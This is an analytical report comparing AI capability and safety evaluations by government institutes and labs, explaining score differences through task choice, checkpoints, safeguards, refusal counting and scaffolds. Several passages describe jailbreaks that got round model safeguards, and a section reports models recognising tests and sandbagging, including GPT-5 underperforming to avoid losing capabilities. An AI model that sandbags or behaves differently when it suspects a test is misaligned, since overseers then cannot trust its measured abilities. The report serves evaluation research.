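The apprentice-level result is less clear. The technical report's summary gives both models 46%, but its results section gives o1 36%, as does US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The number of tasks doesn't show which score is correct, because the results section mentions 13 tasks, and 46% is 6 out of 13, but 36% fits 5 out of 14. Either way, the models differ by about one task at most.

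Chance could explain each of the larger gaps taken separately. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks and the new Sonnet solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI report that o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, so it solved Sonnet's 14 plus 4 more. If the two models were equally good, all 4 tasks that only one of them solved would go to the same model 2 × (1/2)⁴, or about 13%, of the time. At UK AISI's non-expert level, the percentages correspond to 23 tasks for o1 and 26 for Sonnet. Even if Sonnet solved everything o1 did plus 3 more, chance would produce a split that one-sided 25% of the time.

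The reversal as a whole is harder to attribute to chance. Suppose the two models differed on exactly seven tasks, with o1 winning all four on Cybench and Sonnet winning all three in the UK suite. If the choice of suite made no difference, o1's four wins would all fall on Cybench about 3% of the time (1 of 35 possible arrangements). If o1 had also won one of the UK tasks and Sonnet four, the chance of o1 winning all four Cybench tasks would be about 4%. This is modest evidence, from a handful of tasks, that the suites favoured different models.

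The choice of tasks is a plausible reason. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, which accounts for 15 of the 40 Cybench tasks. On the other 37 tasks, o1 solved 15 and Sonnet 14, so a suite with less cryptography could have shown no lead. o1 solved one of the three, Permuted, on all ten attempts, which is good evidence of a real difference, but it solved another only once in ten. The UK result has a similar weakness, because it includes a task, "my first pwnie", that Sonnet solved once in ten attempts and o1 never did.

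The set-ups may also have contributed. On Cybench, o1 kept solving new challenges late in its 100-message limit, after the other models had levelled off. A lower limit would therefore have hurt o1 more than Sonnet, but UK AISI did not publish its limit. The institutes tested a version of o1 that also had faults in calling tools, and each adapted its own scaffold to cope with them. Since each institute used one scaffold with one set of tasks, the results can't separate these causes.

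The institutes' conclusions were closer than their scores. UK AISI judged o1's performance at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to be within the margin of error of the best reference models' performance. In their joint summary, the institutes concluded that o1 was largely comparable to the reference models in all three domains, except that it was more capable on cryptography challenges.

### Whether the Sonnet and software results show the same pattern

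The institutes' positions were reversed in the Sonnet tests. UK AISI found the new Sonnet ahead of the best reference model at both levels, while US AISI found it slightly behind. The US gap was a single task, with 13 solved against 14. The success rates for each task imply that the older Sonnet, released in June 2024, and o1-preview each solved the extra task in one of ten attempts.

If we average over all attempts instead, the new Sonnet scores slightly higher than o1-preview on Cybench (26.5% against 25.8%). Both institutes then rank the new Sonnet first, the older Sonnet second and GPT-4o third among the three models they both reported on. Two random rankings of three models would match one time in six, so this is weak evidence of agreement, but there is no sign of disagreement.

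The new Sonnet returned as a reference model in the o1 tests, so each institute measured it twice, about a month apart:

| Test of the new Sonnet | In the Sonnet report | In the o1 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Non-expert cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 90% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US AISI) | 57% | 49% |

The changes on Cybench and the apprentice tasks each amount to one more success, although the apprentice set also had one fewer task. The fall on MLAgentBench is larger and coincided with a change of rules. US AISI raised the message limit from 60 to 100 but capped the total running time of tools at two hours, whereas an attempt could previously last up to ten hours. It also dropped a task, but that does not explain the fall, because the earlier average without that task would still be 58%. US AISI's score for the same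 model moved by 8 points when it changed the rules, which is nearly as large as the gaps between o1 and Sonnet on the cyber tests.

On software, o1 again did worse relative to other models in the UK tests than in the US ones. In US AISI's tests it scored 48%, against 49% for the best reference model, while in UK AISI's it was 17 points behind the new Sonnet. Chance is unlikely to explain the UK gap here. When the two models are compared by task family, the gap is 2.7 standard errors, and with seven families, chance would produce one that large only about 4% of the time.

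One task family, Bugged Tools, accounts for about 7 of the 17 points. In these tasks the agent must complete a job with external tools that may be faulty. The new Sonnet succeeded 72% of the time and o1 only 24%, over 10,000 attempts per model. The older o1-preview scored 73%, so o1's low score may reflect the tested version's trouble with tools more than weaker software skills. UK AISI had also corrected its software agent after trial runs with the new Sonnet and GPT-4o, and did little to improve it beyond removing serious errors. Without Bugged Tools, the gap would still be 12 points.

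The disagreement is wider for the older Sonnet. Its results average 55% on the UK software tasks, compared with 50% for o1, but on MLAgentBench it scored 30% and o1 scored 48%. The two suites test different work, so both results could be right. UK AISI's machine learning tasks are more like MLAgentBench, but they were so hard that o1 and the new Sonnet both scored 2%.

The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. MLAgentBench measures how much an agent improves a model, and US AISI also reported the best of each model's ten attempts. By that measure o1 came first, with 81% against 78% for o1-preview. The same runs put o1 slightly ahead on the best attempt but only level on a typical one.

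### The one test that both institutes ran

In 2024, the two institutes came closest to running a shared test when they tested Sonnet's safeguards. Both took harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public question set, and both used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) that UK AISI had developed against the older Sonnet.

The institutes graded the answers differently. UK AISI checked only whether the model complied with the request. By this measure, the jailbreak worked on 77.8% of single attempts, and on 97.8% of requests with five attempts at each. US AISI scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and at least half of the answers with this jailbreak scored 4 or 5. An answer that complied but gave only vague guidance could be a full success under UK AISI's grading and score 2 under US AISI's, so the results don't contradict each other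 but can't be compared directly.

US AISI and UK AISI both concluded that attackers could get around the safeguards in most cases. Both used the same jailbreak and also tried others, with varying success. The shared jailbreak makes their agreement less independent, since one that happened to work well on Sonnet would have affected both results.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. UK AISI and CAISI ran two main tests. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, the model receives a known vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it completes in the 41 tasks, up to arbitrary code execution (ACE), which lets an attacker run any program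 on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

A few of the figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which took them from the institutes' charts. Before Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
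|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with ACE | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full solves of The Last Ones | Unpublished | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 for the best |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in ACE, but Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks doesn't prove that it is incapable of ACE. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about 5% of the time. On the cyber range, two equally capable models would produce a gap as wide as 1 in 10 against 7 in 10 only about 2% of the time. Based on Kimi K3's single success, the institutes concluded that, given access, it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. UK AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview.

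The institutes also published an overall cyber score for each model. Kimi K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern a single piece of software. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work, so Kimi K3's score has a wider confidence interval. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how Kimi K3 would do on work that ExploitBench leaves out. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which tests the institutes could run.

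The comparison with US models also has limits. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the models behind the 76% average. They had also disabled those models' safeguards, which the public versions keep. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

This assessment is less informative about agreement between evaluators than the 2024 reports. UK AISI and CAISI don't state which of them ran each test, or whether they both ran any of the tests, so a joint finding from the two governments may rest on only one measurement. Readers also can't see whether their results differed before they were combined.

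It appears to be the latest joint test that the two institutes have published, as of early December 2026. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident that it reported in August, and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October. That month, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, as a technical authority that the institute works with.

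In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3's successor had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability. The July findings don't apply to the new model, and a general index is a poor guide to its cyber skills.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models indicates roughly how long defenders have before anyone can use the abilities of today's best closed models without safeguards that the developer can enforce. UK AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI estimated it at about 8 months in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model tested in April 2026.

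The UK range comes mainly from GLM-5.2. On short cyber tasks, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier, and on cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier. Comparing the headline figures therefore means comparing two different models. But both institutes tested DeepSeek V4 Pro separately, so their results for that model can be compared more directly.

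| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Cyber only | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics |
| Cyber tasks | 70 short tasks, plus cyber ranges | 285 capture-the-flag challenges, with some results estimated |
| Token budget | 2.5 million per short task, 100 million on the range | 1 million on cyber, in CAISI's weighted tokens |
| Closest closed model | Opus 4.5 on short tasks; below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones | GPT-5 |
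| Estimated gap | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on The Last Ones | About 8 months |

UK AISI looks for a closed model with similar scores and counts the months between the two release dates. CAISI fits a single statistical model to the results of many AI models on many tasks. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

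CAISI then converts ability into a points scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three quarters of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI ran only some of the cyber challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the same approach to estimate its score on the full set as 32%.

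Much of the disagreement is about whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, or to GPT-5, from August 2025. Sampling error in CAISI's score is probably too small to explain the disagreement. The best US models gained roughly 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so the stated error of 28 points corresponds to less than a month of progress.

The choice of tasks is a better explanation, because UK AISI's own results differ between types of task by as much as the two institutes' results differ from each other. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released 7 months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber work. That lag is much closer to the 8 months CAISI found than to the 5 months UK AISI found on short tasks. UK AISI gives its range results less weight because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether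 a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

Models can also rank differently on different benchmarks, even within one institute and one domain. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, compared with 42.2% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored higher, at 49.5% compared with 40.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

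Kimi K3 fits the UK estimate on one of its two tests. Its average of 17 steps on The Last Ones is close to the 16 that UK AISI reported for Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. The gap appears wider on ExploitBench, at least to the leading models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as a US official has alleged, and that those outputs would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, Kimi K3 would lag more on cyber than on general tests, but the assessment covered only cyber, so it can't be used to check this.

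UK AISI cautions that its set-up probably slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The low token cap is therefore an unlikely source of error, but this check doesn't show how much a scaffold or further training designed for the open-weight model would help.

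Price could matter more than the word "slightly" suggests. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Giving every model the same number of tokens compares ability fairly, but it understates what an attacker with a fixed budget could do with a cheap model, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

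DeepSeek's own figures imply a much smaller gap than either institute found. According to CAISI, those figures suggest that V4 Pro matches US models released only about two months earlier. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the difference. The model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks are not public. CAISI's estimate of a larger gap deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

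## Whether both evaluators tested the same model

Two evaluators who name the same model may have tested different checkpoints, used different reasoning settings or safeguards, or accessed the model through different hosts or on different dates. Any of these can change a score even if the evaluators used identical methods, so a reader should check for them before attributing a difference between two results to prompts, budgets or grading.

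### Checkpoints and dates

The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the checkpoint UK AISI tested first. It also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to do. UK AISI describes the newer checkpoint as the first model to complete both ranges. Chance could explain the rise on The Last Ones, since two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the corresponding probability for both ranges together is about 7%.

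The two checkpoints also confused a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was better at cyber attack than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the newer checkpoint was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The older checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, and some people who saw little difference between the models were relying on its results. Epoch AI also attributes the apparent similarity to both models scoring near the maximum on many of the benchmarks then available. McFadyen and colleagues avoid the confusion by stating that their data come from the newer checkpoint.

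Published figures for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also differ. OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with the model in April, gives UK AISI's result as 1 success in 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI reported 3 in 10. Neither account explains the change, which could come from another checkpoint, a different set-up or a fresh set of attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. If the two figures had come from different institutes, a reader might have looked for a difference in method.

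A model can change after release while its name stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex. An evaluator who followed OpenAI's advice to run a baseline in Codex would have tested the July version of Sol, while one who used ChatGPT on the same day would have tested the August version. So the date of a test identifies the version only if the report also names the product.

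Early checkpoints can have faults that the released model lacks. US AISI and UK AISI tested a version of o1 that had tool-calling faults, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions. An evaluator who worked around the faults less thoroughly could have got a lower score from the same checkpoint. The institutes gave dated identifiers for the models they compared with o1, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620, but described o1 only by its release date, so a later evaluator couldn't be sure of testing the same version.

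### Reasoning settings and hosting

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at a setting called "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Each developer defines its own labels, so the same label may mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies. Evaluators testing the same model can compare labels directly, but they should also check that they set the same token limit.

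The reasoning setting can change a model's behaviour as well as its score. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. Part of the increase may be because reasoning produces more text in which a model can mention a test. Reasoning also made the Opus version refuse slightly less often, but had little effect on Sonnet's refusals.

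Hosting matters most for open-weight models, which many companies can run. A host may compress the weights to save memory, limit the length of the input or add its own filters. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. An evaluator who later downloaded the model would be running it on a different system, and should first check that they can reproduce a few of the published results.

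The effectiveness of safeguards also depends on who hosts the model. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. A good safeguard result from the developer's service therefore doesn't apply to a downloaded copy.

### Safeguards on or off

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and can also add filters that block requests or answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their filters. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, they are the same underlying model, with classifiers (programs that detect risky content) added to Fable. An evaluator testing Fable learns what its users can obtain, while one testing Mythos learns more about what the underlying model can do. The two evaluators could report very different scores on cyber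 tasks without disagreeing about the model.

The Kimi K3 assessment compared ability, so UK AISI and CAISI were right to disable the US models' safeguards. An evaluator testing the public versions might find a smaller gap between the US models and Kimi K3 because the safeguards would block some of the tasks, and both results could be correct.

Even one institute's finding can combine results from several versions of a model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI one checkpoint representative of the launch version and another with reduced refusals. CAISI's cyber experts used the first and switched to the second when the first refused a request. They concluded that GPT-5.5 was marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, but this describes the two checkpoints used together, so another evaluator would need both to repeat the work.

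Results can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals access to cyber help that it blocks for others, and it may move an account to stricter blocking if the account's activity crosses a risk threshold. An outside evaluator who sent hundreds of attack tasks from an ordinary account could trigger the stricter blocking partway through, and later scores would then fall even though the model had not changed.

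### How evaluators count refusals

Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks and succeeds on a share a of those it attempts. The evaluator can report three different scores:

| Treatment of refusals | Score | With r = 25% and a = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | (1 − r)a | 45% |
| Leave them out | a | 60% |
| Count them as successes | r + (1 − r)a | 70% |

The 15-point gap between evaluators A and B in the earlier example could therefore arise even if the model gave both the same answers. Counting refusals as failures shows what a user would get from this version. Leaving them out estimates the model's ability, but only if the model would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on those it answered. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit. OpenAI published both the original scores and this upper limit for one biology test of GPT-5.5.

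Counting refusals as failures can also reverse a ranking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with questions on rare expert knowledge. The checkpoint scored 53.2%, and the older GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% when SecureBio left out refusals. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and the checkpoint refused about 5%. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 drops to about 48%, while the checkpoint scores about 51% or higher.

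Scores that exclude refusals become unreliable when a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's pathogen test, yet it outscored the GPT-5.5 checkpoint when refusals were excluded. The few questions it answered may have been easier than the rest.

Refusals are harder to classify in agent tasks, because a model can decline a task and then do part of it anyway. SecureBio saw this repeatedly, and in one of its agent tasks every run contained a refusal but the average score was above zero. Excluding those runs would leave no data for the task, and marking them as failures would hide the partial success. Evaluators who want to measure ability should score the work and report refusals separately.

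Evaluators should also separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.4 included OpenAI's filters, while its tests of the GPT-5.5 checkpoint did not. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts, but SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the released model would refuse them.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. It may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The same checkpoint could therefore produce different results if one evaluator's set-up looks more artificial than another's.

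Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. It gave the model information suggesting that a high score could lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release, giving it a reason to score below 50%. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But 52% of those samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none without the incentive. In some samples the model named the kind of test.

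The model may have answered honestly because it had no inclination to underperform, or because it recognised that the test was about underperformance. The figures are some evidence against the second explanation. Even if every wrong answer fell among the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model got about 99% of those samples right. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that awareness in its Mythos 5 model is significant and "not always verbalized".

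Earlier models underperformed in such tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, records similar evidence for a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. So when a model has a reason to fail, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

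Apollo could detect the signs in GPT-5.5 because OpenAI has given Apollo access to reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported a near-perfect score with no caveat.

The set-up also affects how often a model recognises a test. In Petri, an open-source tool, one AI model simulates the users and tool outputs that another model sees. Souly and colleagues built a more realistic scaffold on top of Petri that imitates Anthropic's coding agent. Every model they tested mentioned a test less often in the new scaffold than in standard Petri. In paired comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new scaffold's transcript less test-like 74% of the time.

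On ordinary coding tasks, the best model distinguished the new scaffold from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise, apparently because the tasks were suspicious. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in either case. Their results show that a scaffold can change a model's awareness of being tested, but they don't show that this awareness changed a capability score.

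Awareness rates also depend on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refuses or mentions a test. Suppose Petri produces four versions of a conversation, and the model mentions a test in all but the last. The awareness rate is 0% if evaluators count only the last version, 75% if they average all four, and 100% if they count a mention in any version.

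A model's strong awareness of being tested can also lead an evaluator to withhold a verdict. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* relays that the model's awareness was one reason Apollo couldn't properly evaluate its alignment. Another evaluator might have published a score from similar data.

### The tested version and the released version

Developers often keep changing a model or its safeguards while outsiders test it. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before release and found a way around them. OpenAI then made several updates, but UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

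OpenAI states that the launch configuration blocked every serious failure that its external testing campaigns had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public has only OpenAI's word for this. The criticism is fair for the final configuration, since the favourable results come from OpenAI's own system card. But UK AISI's failure to verify the safeguards doesn't show that they were weak. UK AISI's and OpenAI's findings don't contradict each other, because they are about different configurations.

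The problem also does not affect UK AISI's capability results, because filters added before launch limit what users can obtain without changing the underlying model's capabilities.

Apollo's list describes some tested versions as "early" and others as "near-final" or "representative". These labels are helpful but don't show how much the model changed afterwards. SecureBio plans to rerun its tests on the released GPT-5.5 because the checkpoints it tested differed slightly from that version. Other evaluators could do the same with a small, fixed set of tasks, and decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

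### A minimum description of the tested system

OpenAI recommends that reports state the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards. To tell whether two evaluators tested the same model, readers need more detail about the model itself:

| Item | What to state | Example from the tests of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Its identifier, and any known difference from the released version | SecureBio: the later of two pre-release checkpoints, slightly different from the released model |
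| Reasoning | The developer's label for the setting, and any token limit | SecureBio: "xhigh" on its question sets |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, whether the developer had reduced refusals, and the type of account | SecureBio: biology filters off, the model's own refusals left in place |
| Hosting | Who ran the model, and through which product or interface | SecureBio: OpenAI's programming interface |
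| Dates | The first and last day of access | SecureBio: 2 to 9 April 2026 |
| Refusals | How many, whether from the model or a filter, and how they affected the score | SecureBio: full or partial refusals in 23% of samples on one agent task, all by the model |
| Test awareness | How often it appeared, and whether the evaluator could read the reasoning | Apollo: moderate or stronger signs in 22.1% of samples overall |

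A developer that does not want to publish internal identifiers could give each checkpoint a code name and use it with every evaluator. Readers could then see whether two reports describe the same checkpoint.

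## How prompts and scaffolds change results

Evaluators who run the same checkpoint at the same settings can still get different scores because they write their own prompts and choose their own scaffolds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published scores for Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores, respectively, as 84.3% and 88.0% for Mythos 5, 83.4% and 84.3% for Fable 5, and 78.9% and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source scaffold. These gaps are 1 to 4 points, but on one benchmark a change of scaffold moved GPT-5.4's score by 44 points.

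### A simple ReAct loop

Many scaffolds are elaborations of the simple ReAct loop. In a cyber task, it works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far.
2. The model reasons about the situation and requests an action, such as a command that lists the open ports on a server.
3. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the record.
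4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

Even a simple scaffold involves choices that affect the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one for a benchmark of software bugs from real projects. The model gets a terminal and two file-editing tools, and after every turn the scaffold shows it how many tokens it has left. The prompt also instructs the model not to change the project's tests, because the grader uses the original tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function while correctly fixing a bug, and the grader would mark the fix as a failure.

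### What richer scaffolds add

ReAct carries out whatever the model proposes, so one careless command can ruin an attempt. Triframe, which METR first developed for OpenAI's o1-preview, adds planning and a vote before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model each propose an action, and further copies compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated one. This can help an attempt succeed if the model is better at picking out a good action than at proposing one on the first try. Planning can also make results worse. In one run, METR saw Opus 4.5 follow a four-step plan to the last step, recognise that its solution was poor and submit it anyway.

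A long attack produces more text than a model can read at once. A scaffold without compaction must then end the run or drop the oldest text, which might include a password that the model found early. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber ranges when the scaffold uses compaction, and concludes that a scaffold without it would understate what such a model can do.

If a request to the model times out and the scaffold doesn't retry it, the evaluator may record a failure that the model did not cause. According to OpenAI, a scaffold that keeps the agent's progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler set-up.

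Tools and instructions influence how an agent approaches a problem. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied this on CORE-Bench, where an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. In one task, GPT-5.4 ran in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and found that the links to its data were broken. It searched the web instead and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, the same model worked out why the program was crashing, changed one setting and finished. Opus 4.6 also met broken links in CORE-Agent, but it repaired them and passed. GPT-5.4's failure therefore came from both the faulty set-up and the model's reaction to it.

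Nadgir and colleagues found that agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote it from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where they saw both approaches, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents rewrote code on harder tasks. Agents in Codex repaired the original code 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents in CORE-Agent. Changing the number of subagents (helpers that work on part of a task) made less difference. When GPT-5.4 in Codex could use up to 1, 3, 6 or 9 subagents, its scores differed by at most two tasks out of 39.

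Scaffolds also affect tests of safeguards. According to OpenAI, UK AISI used Codex to build a custom scaffold for its attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The scaffold inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and preserved it from turn to turn. An evaluator who entered the same bypass by hand might have found the safeguards more robust.

### Tests that keep the model and change the scaffold

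Several evaluators have run the same model in different scaffolds on the same tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in each of three scaffolds and registered predictions in advance. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), covers software repair. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested automated AI research by giving agents ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model.

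| Source | Tasks | Scaffolds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | Software tasks, scored as a time horizon | Claude Code or Codex against METR's own | No significant difference for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 |
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | Several | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Starace | 139 GAIA questions, three attempts each | ReAct and two planning scaffolds | Up to 28 points for Opus 4.7; 4 to 6 for GPT-5.5 |
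| *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* | 45 CORE-Bench tasks | CORE-Agent and Claude Code | Opus 4.5: 42% and 78%; Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 39 tasks in a corrected CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent and the developer's scaffold | GPT-5.4: 51% and 95%; Opus 4.6: 100% and 92% |
| CAIS | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | A bare terminal and Codex | GPT models 4 to 25 points higher in Codex |
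| Rank and colleagues | 28 training jobs | OpenCode and the developer's scaffold | GPT-5.1 Codex Max: 8% and 20%; Opus 4.5: 17% in both |

METR's result is surprising because Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in only 14.5%, so the data lean towards Triframe. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the estimate barely changed.

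One explanation is that people normally use these products interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes spent most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers. METR thinks that better prompts could moderately improve the products' results, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might use Codex better.

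Both the size and the cause of the 28-point gap on GAIA are uncertain. A software fault interrupted many of the Anthropic models' attempts, mostly in the planning scaffolds. Starace gets 28 points by leaving those attempts out, but only 14 by counting them as failures. ReAct also had a full web browser where the planning scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared one set of tools, and both raised Opus 4.7's odds of success by a similar factor, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools could account for much of the gap.

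The Claude Haiku 4.5 results are better evidence that the structure matters. On the easier questions, the model scored only 23% in a scaffold that wrote a plan and then followed it. It did clearly better in the other planning scaffold, which had the same tools but checked the work as it went. All of these runs had reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before acting may already do some of the planning itself, so a separate planner might add less.

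On the original CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5's scores with CORE-Agent and Claude Code differed by 36 points. On the corrected version, Nadgir and colleagues found that it scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. The two versions contain different tasks, but the smaller gap suggests that faults in the benchmark had widened the original one. For GPT-5.4, the gap between scaffolds is 17 of 39 tasks, which is far too large to be due to chance.

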